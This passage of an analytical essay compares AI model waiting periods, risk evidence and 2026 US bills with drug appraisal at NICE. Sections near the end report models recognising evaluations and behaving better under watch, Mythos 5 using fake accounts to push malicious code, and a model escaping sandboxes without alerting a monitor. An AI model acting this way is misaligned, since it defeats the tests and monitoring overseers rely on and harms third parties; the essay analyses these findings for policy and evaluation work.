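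*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a LessWrong post by annawang (2026), proposed a more detailed design three weeks earlier. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, and could then use that version only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because problems that involve long tasks, memory or many agents working together take longer to show up. In an emergency, the auditor could release one version early, for instance to counter another model already doing damage.

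Hill and colleagues found it hard at NICE to tell when a product had become a new version. The fingerprint solves this problem because any change to a model's weights produces a new fingerprint and starts a new wait. A developer who files snapshots throughout training can use each one when its waiting period ends, so work continues with a model that is always some days old.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, published OpenAI's proposal *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's second essay. They called for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved, and a company could pass each one only after showing that its safeguards were sufficient. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how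 well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

| Proposal | Length | What the company may not do meanwhile | What lifts the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's proposed law | 60 to 90 days at first | Use the model to make future models more capable | Time |
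| Anthropic's voluntary wait | 14 days | The same | Time |
| annawang's design | 10 days, perhaps rising to 90 | Use the model for anything except safety testing | Time |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | None set | Go beyond the capability limit | Evidence of sufficient safeguards |

The last column matters most when the evidence is poor. A company whose tests were too weak to find anything may go ahead after a timed wait, but a limit tied to safeguards would stop it until it had enough evidence. This second default is closer to "only in research" and is safer if nobody trusts the tests. It can also hold up a useful model indefinitely, because no one has said how much evidence would be enough.

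### How much time a waiting period buys

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thought the 14-day delay almost worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumed that Anthropic would lose the ability to stop its AI after six more generations of models, and that no progress would happen during each wait. Under these assumptions, both of which he considered generous, the six waits would add up to 84 days.

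Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, was more positive. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development and has modelled how fast AI research will speed up as AI does more of it. In that model, a 60- to 90-day wait delays the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait delays them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These figures are medians of very wide distributions and assume that the wait applies to every small improvement in a model from January 2027.

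*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same forecasting model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence. A 60-day wait delays it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37, less than half of Häggström's 84. The delay is small because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Both calculations use the same forecasting model, so their rough agreement is not independent support for it.

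In his September essay, Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, but 126 days is about a third of a year. The proposed waits are therefore much too short for the purpose he gave for slowing down, unless the agency greatly lengthens them, which he allowed for.

Lifland's estimate for the pretraining delay is even smaller, a median of two to three days, though he thinks that is slightly too low. Amodei had called six weeks a very substantial delay, since the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, because Amodei was measuring the delay against Anthropic's lead over its rivals and Lifland against the date when AI becomes dangerous. A company can lose a good part of its lead without changing that date much.

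The critics also want different things. Lifland's group thinks the world needs many years of slower AI progress, which would probably require an agreement with China, and it favors pausing AI research now to help negotiate one. Within the United States, it prefers limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research to blocking models at a capability threshold, because the science of risk assessment is too weak to settle when a model should be blocked. Häggström considers 14 days better than no wait, but he objects that Anthropic could also stop building such models, with or without its rivals. In HTA terms, his objection is that the company did not consider a "reject" verdict.

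### Working out the best wait

A waiting period can serve to delay superintelligence or to test a particular model before anyone relies on it. For testing, the best length is easy to calculate given the inputs. Every number in the calculation below is illustrative, and nobody has estimated the inputs for a real model.

Suppose that a new model is dangerous with probability *p*, and that using a dangerous model causes a loss *L*. A safe model brings a benefit *b* for each day of use. Tests run throughout the wait, and if there is a danger they find it at a steady rate of 1/τ a day, so τ is the average number of days they take. By day *t* they have found it with probability 1 − e^(−t/τ). Compared with using the model immediately, a wait of *t* days is worth

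$$V(t) = pL\left(1 - e^{-t/\tau}\right) - (1-p)\,b\,t$$

The first term is the loss that the tests are expected to prevent, and the second is the benefit that users of a safe model go without. Early days of testing find more than later ones, while every day of delay costs the same. The best wait ends when another day would cost as much as it is expected to save, which gives

$$t^* = \tau \ln\left(\frac{pL}{(1-p)\,b\,\tau}\right)$$

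If the expression in brackets is below one, the best wait is zero.

In one example, a model has a 2% chance of being dangerous, the danger would cause a loss equal to 5,000 days of the model's benefit, and tests take 30 days on average. The expected loss from immediate use is 100 days of benefit. If the model would stay useful for a year, it looks like good value on average, so the answer to the first of the seven questions is yes. Waiting is still better than immediate use, and the best wait is about 37 days. The table gives the value of each wait in days of benefit, for this loss and for one four times as large.

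| Wait | Chance that tests have found a danger, if there is one | Chance of danger left if they found nothing | Value, *L* = 5,000 | Value, *L* = 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 37% | 1.3% | 24 | 135 |
| 37 days | 71% | 0.6% | 35 | 247 |
| 60 days | 86% | 0.3% | 28 | 287 |
| 78 days | 93% | 0.15% | 16 | 294 |
| 90 days | 95% | 0.1% | 7 | 292 |

At the smaller loss, a 14-day wait gives about two-thirds of the value of the best wait, and a 90-day wait is barely better than none. At the larger loss, the best wait is about 78 days. Any wait between 60 and 90 days is almost as good, but a 14-day wait gives less than half of that value. If the loss might be very large, waiting too long is a smaller mistake than not waiting long enough, because each extra day gives up at most one day of benefit.

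The same calculation can also be used to find how large the loss must be for each proposed delay to be the best one. With the other inputs unchanged, 14 days is the best wait if the loss equals about six years of the model's benefit, 60 days if it equals about 30 years, and 90 days if it equals about 81 years. Anyone who proposes a delay therefore implicitly assumes a size for the loss, given the chance of danger and the speed of the tests.

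#### The input that matters most

The best length of wait depends most on the stakes, *pL* relative to *b*. Doubling the chance of danger *p* or the loss *L* adds about 21 days, and so does halving the daily benefit *b*. People's estimates of *p* and *L* differ by factors of ten or a hundred, and a tenfold larger loss adds 69 days.

The speed of the tests has a modest effect on the best length of wait. If they take 15 days on average instead of 30, the best wait falls from 37 days to 29. If they take 60 days, it falls to 32, because slow tests make each day of waiting less productive. At a loss of 5,000 days of benefit, the best wait is never more than about 38 days, whatever the testing speed. Speed has a large effect on the value of the wait, which is 57 days of benefit with the fast tests, 35 with the original ones and 10 with the slow ones. A regulator could therefore gain more from faster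 tests than from fine-tuning the number of days.

The formula assumes that the tests would eventually find any danger, which is disputed. If the tests could never find half of the dangers, the best wait would be 16 days, and the remaining risk would be a reason not to use the model at all.

The daily benefit, *b*, is only the difference between the new model and the old one, which researchers can still use while they wait. Gould and Bostock found such short delays for the same reason. Waiting therefore does little to slow progress, but it also gives up little benefit. If *b* is really a quarter of what the example assumes, the best wait rises to 78 days, just as it does when the loss is four times as large.

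A company in a race, though, may also lose customers and staff each day to a rival that did not wait. That loss largely disappears if everyone has to wait. This could explain why Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for the industry but adopted 14 for Anthropic. With tests that take 30 days on average, both choices would be best if the company lost about 5 to 13 times as much per day by waiting alone as by waiting together with its rivals. A law that applied to every developer would remove most of this difference, at least within one country. But Amodei may have chosen the 14 days with less calculation than this explanation implies, as he presented them as a first small step.

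The formula omits two things that favour a longer wait. A developer can often repair a fault that the tests find, so finding it may save the model as well as prevent the loss. Safety methods may also improve in the meantime. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* makes a similar point about a heart patient choosing when to have risky bypass surgery, whose choice depends partly on whether a more skilful surgeon might soon be available. The patient's illness also makes delay dangerous, and some people think the world is in a comparable position because AI might cure diseases that kill people every day. The loss from delaying those cures belongs in *b*.

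### Learning in the laboratory or in use

The formula also assumes that testers can find a danger before anyone uses the model for its real purpose. Two groups of economists disagree about how fast to adopt AI, largely because they differ on this assumption.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modelled an economy in which many industries can adopt a new technology that raises productivity but might do harm, and society learns about the risk over time. They found that adoption should start slowly and then speed up. If the possible damage is proportional to the productivity gain, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. Unregulated companies adopt too fast when they do not bear all of the damage. A rule that treats every industry alike helps but generally does not achieve the best rate of adoption.

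In their model, society learns simply because time passes. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, called this "lab learning" and replaced it with learning from use. In each of the two periods in Gans's model, a planner chooses how widely to adopt AI, from 0 (nowhere) to 1 (everywhere). Adoption brings a benefit *b* and, with probability μ, a larger damage *d*. If AI is harmful, the chance that the harm shows up in the first period equals the level of adoption, so the planner is certain to learn whether AI is harmful only by adopting it everywhere, and learns nothing without adopting it.

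If adoption is reversible, the planner who adopts fully and sees harm can stop. The expected value is

$$b - \mu d + \delta(1-\mu)\,b$$

where δ is the weight on the second period. The first two terms are the result of the first period, and the last is the benefit of continuing if no harm appears. Full adoption is worthwhile when μ is less than (1 + δ)b/(d + δb). (The 2024 conference version of the paper has a minus sign in the denominator, which does not follow from the expression above; the argument survives the correction.) Without learning, the planner would adopt only if μ were less than b/d. So some technologies that look like poor value are worth adopting for what their use reveals, as was the invented drug with a 30% chance of success when the evidence could come only from wide use.

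If adoption is irreversible, a planner who discovers harm must continue to bear it. Partial adoption is then often best, because the planner learns something while committing to less. The table gives an example in which the damage is three times the benefit and δ = 0.9. Without learning, the planner would adopt if the chance of harm were below 33%.

| Chance of harm | Best first-period adoption if reversible | Best first-period adoption if irreversible |
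|---|---|---|
| 10% | Full | Full |
| 30% | Full | 59% |
| 35% | Full | 46% |
| 45% | Full | None |
| 60% | None | None |

Gans concludes that learning from use generally favours faster adoption, especially if adoption is reversible. This conclusion assumes harms of ordinary size, and Gans had in mind lost jobs, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity. Gans noted that fears of catastrophe mostly concern a more general kind of AI than the one in the model. If the damage is 1,000 times the benefit, a planner should adopt only if the chance of harm is below about 0.19%, even when adoption is fully reversible. Without learning, the limit would be 0.1%. That difference is small when nobody can estimate the chance of harm to within a factor of ten.

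The economists' disagreement is close to one version of the fourth HTA question, which asks whether the research could go ahead without approval. Acemoglu and Lensman in effect assume that it can, which makes waiting attractive. Gans assumes that it cannot, so a planner who waits loses the benefits of earlier use and learns nothing.

Frontier models probably fall between the two. Testers can check before wider use whether a model can write exploits or help someone make a weapon. They would find it much harder to learn from a short test whether a model behaves well over weeks of research alongside thousands of copies of itself. annawang acknowledges this in giving a reason for lengthening the wait. If such faults appear only in use, a longer wait of the kind Amodei proposes would not reveal them.

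The HTA framework offers a way around this, since "only in research" allows use inside a study. During the wait, a company could run a small trial in which the new model does the work on the next generation that it would otherwise do after the wait. Outside evaluators would watch, and the company would commit to discarding whatever the model produced. The trial would provide some of the learning from use that Gans describes while keeping adoption reversible. Anthropic's 14-day rule forbids this kind of trial because the work would be capabilities research. The rule allows the company to use the model for safety research, which may reveal some of the same faults because the model would be working on similar tasks with similar tools.

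## Evidence without trials: the dispute over Anthropic's 2026 risk report

A waiting period before use helps only if the tests run during it can find a danger. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August and covering the period to 15 July, Anthropic described what its tests and safeguards can establish. It concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models that pursue unintended aims, was low. In February it had called the same risk very low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

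### How Anthropic argued for "low"

The rating mainly concerns Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal model that Anthropic calls Model 2. Anthropic based the rating on eight claims. It considered the models unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm unnoticed. It expected little harm from known misalignment or from misalignment that appears only in certain situations. It thought a model was very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affected everything it did and that nobody had noticed, but if one did, it thought its safeguards were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. It also thought that its safeguards would probably contain the milder kinds of misalignment, that it had considered the right dangers, and that there was little risk of somebody deliberately building misalignment into a model.

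Since the safeguards are weakest against hidden, pervasive misalignment, much depends on how well Anthropic can rule it out. The company offered four arguments against it: its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, a review of how it had trained the new models, and the alignment assessment, a set of tests of the models' behaviour. The first and last overlap, because earlier models look well aligned partly because similar tests found nothing seriously wrong with them. A blind spot in the tests would therefore weaken both arguments.

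Anthropic in effect listed this among its limitations when it wrote that models might recognise tests more often than it believed. It also disclosed mistakes, including that classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on some 133 million contractor chats over eleven months. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists others, including agents that ran unmonitored with access to sensitive resources, and training that put pressure on the reasoning models write down before they answer. If training rewards reasoning that looks good to a grader, the written reasoning becomes a poorer guide to what the model is doing.

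Incidents in real use are another source of evidence, but people can interpret the same incident in opposite ways. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that cases in which Claude had hacked outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and did not show misaligned goals. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised the company for this claim. Anthropic later backed away from the letter. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei accepted the company could have handled it better.

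### Why METR agreed and still objected

When NICE appraises a drug, the manufacturer submits evidence, an independent academic group critiques it, and a committee decides. Anthropic both presented the evidence on its own models and judged it. Two months later METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, played a role similar to the academic group's, but it had no power over the result.

In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' still limited abilities, and less on the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

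How long the conclusion holds depends on the reason for it. Good alignment training or strong safeguards might carry over to the next model, but limited ability will not, because developers are working to make models more capable. The reviewers published on 20 October, more than three months after the date the report covers.

METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described its review as relatively lightweight. Examples in that version that Anthropic had withheld from the public led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR did not have the wider access that Anthropic later announced for outside evaluators. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

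Anthropic relied on its own tests, experiments and records, while METR relied on Anthropic's description of them and on its own judgement of what the models could do. Neither had a comparison group, and nobody can observe how often such models cause catastrophes.

METR had wider access, including extensive internal data, when it studied a different danger, that AI might speed up AI research too much, but uncertainty remained. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers, and added that much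 of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to take much of this on trust. NICE also accepts confidential data from companies, but the committee that makes the decision sees it.

### AI does have randomised trials

Randomised trials of AI are possible. The chest X-ray study in five NHS trusts was one, and another tested whether AI helps beginners do laboratory biology, a question close to catastrophic risk.

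*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks between June and August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone, and fixed the analysis in advance. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core series, as did five of the 76 without it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

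Reading this result as proof that AI gives no help repeats the mistake of treating the Scottish infertility result as zero. Under Claxton's rule, a developer should plan on roughly the estimated 1.4 and ask separately whether a larger trial would be worth its cost. The trial also tested models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about Mythos 5, which Anthropic released a year later.

Ordinary uses are easier to test. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a trial with nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey. Some practised maths with a chatbot much like ChatGPT, some with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and the rest with their books. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the hint-giving one by 127%. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who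 had used only their books, while students who had received hints did about as well as the book group.

That trial could measure how much the students had learned, which was the outcome that mattered. Researchers cannot do the same for a catastrophe. They could not ethically let one happen, and randomisation would not isolate its effects, since an epidemic started with a model's help would also infect the control group.

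Estimating the rate of rare failures also takes very large samples. If testers see no failures in *n* independent runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). After 10,000 clean runs, the rate might still be 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300 failures a day for a company that gave its models a million such tasks a day. This bound also assumes that the models behave the same way in tests as in use.

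### How health agencies fill the same gap

Health agencies also have to decide before anyone has measured the outcome that matters. They can use a surrogate outcome, an early measurement that stands in for a later one, such as tumour shrinkage for survival. NICE's methods manual ranks the evidence for a surrogate. The strongest comes from trials in which treatments that improved the surrogate also improved the final outcome by a corresponding amount, followed by a consistent association between the two, and then a plausible biological explanation.

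A plausible explanation can be badly wrong. After a heart attack, patients with extra heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors gave them drugs that suppress those beats. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt et al., 1991) reports on about 1,500 patients for whom such drugs did suppress the beats. Of those who stayed on the drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 in a placebo group of nearly the same size.

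The surrogate measures for an AI catastrophe include how often a model cheats or tries to leave its sandbox, the closed environment in which testers run it. The link between these measures and catastrophe is plausible but unconfirmed, because no such catastrophe has happened. Developers could get better evidence for part of the link by checking whether models that did worse in tests also caused more incidents in real use.

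A linked model joins several pieces of evidence into a chain. NICE's assessors did this for fracture software, linking the number of fractures staff caught to patients' health gains. A chain for misalignment might multiply the chance that a model is misaligned by the chance that tests miss it and then by the chance that monitoring misses what it does. Multiplying average miss rates could understate the risk. Suppose tests miss 30% of misaligned models and monitoring misses 30%. If the two are independent, 9% of misaligned models get past both. But a model that gets past the tests is probably better than average at getting past monitoring. If monitoring misses 80% of those models, 24% get past both.

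When there are no data for a link, health economists ask experts for probabilities, as they did for the angina machine. Some methods give more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers. Anthropic graded its claims with phrases such as "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely", but a value-of-information analyst would need a probability distribution for each claim.

People can also misjudge what they have seen first-hand. In a 2025 trial, METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR noted that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from surveys. It judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported the claim it had made in February that the risk from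 automated research was very low.

AI tools have improved greatly since that trial. METR tried to repeat it but reported in early 2026 that the comparison was unreliable, because many programmers were unwilling to do some of their work without AI. Trials of a drug can have the same problem after it is approved, because patients may be unwilling to go without it.

### What a weak test is worth

If tests are the main source of evidence, the value of that evidence depends on the quality of the tests. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model does 50 units of harm, and releasing a safe one brings 10 units of benefit. Without a test, the expected value of release is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 units.

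Now the developer runs a test and releases the model only if it passes. The test catches a share *s* of dangerous models, called its sensitivity, and wrongly fails a share *f* of safe ones, its false-alarm rate. Release on these terms is worth

$$9(1-f) - 5(1-s) = 4 + 5s - 9f$$

so the test adds 5*s* − 9*f*. If that is negative, the developer does better to ignore the test and release the model anyway, and the test is worth nothing. This is the test's EVSI, before subtracting the cost of running it. A perfect test would be worth 5.

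| Share of dangerous models caught | No false alarms | 5% false alarms | 20% false alarms | 40% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.5 | 1.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 2.05 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 80% | 4.0 | 3.55 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| 95% | 4.75 | 4.3 | 2.95 | 1.15 |

A test that catches 30% of dangerous models and falsely flags 20% of safe ones has no value. A flagged model has a 14% chance of being dangerous, up from 10% before the test, but release stays worthwhile until that chance reaches about 17%, so the developer would release the model whatever the result. With the same false-alarm rate, a test has to catch more than 36% of dangerous models to have any value.

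The same weak test can have value when the decision is closer. If releasing a dangerous model causes a loss of 90 units, release and refusal are equally good on present evidence, and the 30% test is worth 0.9 units. If the loss is 200 units, the developer should hold the model back unless a test clears it, and a test with 20% false alarms must catch more than 64% of dangerous models to justify release. A poor test therefore has no value when present evidence clearly supports either release or refusal, because its result would not change the decision.

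The example also shows how METR could consistently accept the rating but reject the argument for it. Passing the 30% test lowers the chance of danger only from 10% to about 9%. If Anthropic's methods were that weak, a reviewer who already thought the risk was low would still think so after reading the results, and for the same reasons.

### When a model suspects a test

In its earlier review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) disagreed with the company mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, because a model that recognised the tests might behave better in them.

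The AI Security Institute (AISI) has since found that models often suspect they are being tested. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The model may have been right, and its suspicion does not mean that it behaved differently. But according to the Chinese news site iFeng, AISI also found that models sometimes change their behaviour depending on whether somebody is monitoring them.

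In the example, a test that catches 80% of dangerous models when they behave as they would in real use, with 20% false alarms, is worth 2.2. If a quarter of dangerous models recognise the test and behave well during it, the test catches only 60% and is worth 1.2. If half do, it catches 40% and is worth 0.2. Above 55%, it is worth nothing. The developer may not notice the decline, because a less sensitive test flags fewer models, which makes the models appear safer. When half of the dangerous models behave well during the test, the share of all models that fail drops from 26% to 22%.

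During an AISI evaluation, Anthropic's Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Anthropic and AISI both found it the most aggressive model they had tested, and newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes their dispute over whether better training or awareness of the evaluation explains the improvement. The obvious check is to compare a model's behaviour when it suspects a test with its behaviour when it does not. If it suspects a test 96% of the time, only 40 of 1,000 runs will be ones in which it does not, and those 40 may differ from the rest in other ways.

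Monitoring in real use could make up for weak tests, and Anthropic's case relies on it. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical paper behind AISI's findings, concluded that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing out any working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was problems that would take about six minutes. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning has less evidence if the model can do more without writing it down.

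AISI also tested, in a simulation, whether a monitor that saw only a model's actions would catch the model leaving its sandbox. Mythos 5.2 was tested with its safeguards switched off. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts it carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, against less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all of the attempts that needed the most complex actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

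Medical researchers measure a diagnostic test's sensitivity by giving it to patients whose disease another method has already confirmed. The nearest equivalent for AI developers is to train some models to be misaligned on purpose and count how many their tests catch. Anthropic's experiments with training designed to produce misalignment are a step in that direction. Medical researchers distrust sensitivity figures that come from severely ill patients, because advanced disease is easier to detect. Deliberately misaligned models may also be easier to detect, so a developer whose tests catch 80% of these models should assume a lower figure for a model that became misaligned by accident.

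## Who would decide, and in what unit: the US bills of 2026

METR could criticise Anthropic's evidence but had no power to stop the company using its models, whereas NICE can stop the NHS paying for a drug. By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three bills that would give somebody comparable power over frontier models, and Anthropic had circulated its own draft. None of the four is law, and they differ on who should decide and who should have to prove what.

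### What gives a NICE verdict its force

A separate regulator, not NICE, decides whether a company may sell a drug in Britain, and a company that NICE turns down can still sell to private patients. NICE's power comes from the NHS, which buys medicines for nearly everyone. When NICE recommends a drug in a technology appraisal, the NHS in England must by law fund it, normally within three months. When NICE refuses, the company loses most of its market, which is why the makers of the multiple sclerosis drugs cut their prices.

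It also helps that NICE compares each drug with the care patients would otherwise get, so the committee and the company are arguing about the same question. NICE publishes its reasoning, consults on drafts and hears appeals, so a company that is turned down can see which evidence it lacked. Ministers can still depart from NICE's advice, as they did when they funded chest X-ray software that NICE had recommended only for research.

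Nobody buys AI on behalf of a whole population. A government could refuse to use a model in its own offices, but the developer would keep its other customers, and a cyberattack using the model could harm people who aren't customers. Restricting a model therefore requires the force of law. The Commerce Department showed that the federal government could stop a model when it used export controls against Fable 5 in June. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) observed that the country still had no clear answer on who should make that decision, on what evidence, or how the public would know it was justified.

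### The four proposals

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three bills from Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations of advanced models and would let the government block a dangerous one. None would override stronger state laws, although a Senate draft would have done so, as Stan (2026) described in September in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

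The MONITOR Act, from the Democratic senator Adam Schiff, would create a licensing system requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them, and would require models to meet government safety standards. The FRONTIER Act, which the Democrat Lori Trahan has revised, would rely on outside evaluators and set no binding federal standards.

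Politico published a leaked copy of Anthropic's draft bill in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that outside evaluators would assess companies for catastrophic risk but could certify themselves as qualified. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model.

| Proposal | Who tests | Who can block | If the government does nothing | Status in early December 2026 |
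|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Regulator, by withholding approval | The model stays unreleased | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Commerce Secretary | A model that has met the standards can go ahead | Discussion draft, published on 2 December |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Government | Release goes ahead | Revised text, with no Republican formally on it |
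| Anthropic's draft | Self-certified evaluators | Federal court | Release goes ahead | Leaked on 16 October; Anthropic has promised changes |

The three bills have little time left, because the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 and any bill that has not passed by then lapses and must be reintroduced. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. The three bills are better read as opening positions for the next Congress, which the Democrats will control.

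### Who has to prove what

Under a licensing system, the developer has to show that its model is safe enough. Celeste Maloy, the Republican sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, similarly argues in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) that companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before powerful systems go into wide use.

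Anthropic's draft puts the burden on the government. The department would have to make its own detailed case, separate from any evaluator's findings, and the court would decide every question without deferring to either. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) gives the threshold as an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. Anthropic had proposed a broader standard in June. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, its policy framework would have let governments act against models that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", which could include risks that are not yet imminent.

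Claxton's objection to significance tests also applies to a rule that releases a model unless somebody proves it dangerous, because such a rule treats unproven danger as zero. The illustrative model from the discussion of weak tests brings 10 units of benefit if it is safe. If it would do 200 units of harm when dangerous, blocking it is right once the chance of danger passes about 5%. A court that blocks only when danger is more likely than not would allow the model's release even at a 30% chance of danger, for an expected net loss of 53 units.

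Requiring proof of safety can also lead to losses. With the earlier figures of a 10% chance of danger and 50 units of harm, release is worth 4 units on average, and a regulator who insists on proof that no test can supply loses that value. If the harm would be 200 units, release loses 11 units on average, and a rule requiring proof of danger would allow that loss when no test can supply the proof. Legislators who choose a burden of proof are therefore deciding what happens when the evidence is poor, and the right choice depends on how severe they think the harm would be.

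The burden of proof also affects how much evidence there will be. A developer that must prove safety has a reason to pay for good tests, but if the government must prove it wrong, the developer has a reason not to look too hard. Healthcare payers face the same problem with drug companies after a drug is approved. Self-certified evaluators would make the problem worse. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point."

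Nathan Calvin, the policy advocate who had criticised Anthropic's letter to Congress, also pointed out that the draft directs the court to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model in use. The court would already have considered the danger when it decided whether the threshold was met, but it would not be calculating net benefit if it then weighed only the harms of blocking.

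Anthropic's position is easier to understand after June, when it lost two products for 18 days because of a letter that gave no details. A court would at least publish its reasons, as NICE does. That is a good argument for a right of appeal, but a weaker one for requiring the government to win in court before a dangerous model comes off the market, since the FDA can refuse a drug and defend the refusal afterwards.

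Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said that the draft's language overriding state law was "not precise enough" and would change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes his explanation that the draft translated existing ideas for a few congressional offices and left out some things Anthropic would like to see in law. Mowshowitz replies that the omissions matter because a company circulates a bill to show what it is asking for.

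### Conditions, and what follows a refusal

None of the four proposals has a clear equivalent of "approval with research". The SAFE AI Act comes closest. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit how fast the capabilities of a company's models grow and require a specified level of human oversight. These conditions apply to how a company develops models, and CAISI could use them to forbid fully automated AI research. They would also give legal force to the kind of restraint Amodei seeks with his proposed waiting period.

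MONITOR's regulator could also attach conditions to a licence. For example, it could approve a model for vetted users first, and for the public only after outsiders had attacked its safeguards for a set number of weeks. This would set out in advance the steps that Anthropic improvised with Mythos. The regulator would need to state the study, the date and the default, because the multiple sclerosis scheme failed on these points.

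The effect of a refusal depends on the bill. Without a licence, the model does not go on sale, but if the licence covers only release, the company can keep using the model to build the next one. The SAFE AI Act would also cover internal use, with civil penalties for violations. It would also make developers liable when a model takes unintended actions that hurt third parties, so a company would still carry some risk after a model passed its tests.

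The bill's weakness is that most of its measures would take 18 months to start, while Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2 in under eight months. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but for the first year and a half the government would lack the tests needed to decide when to use them.

### The rules already in force

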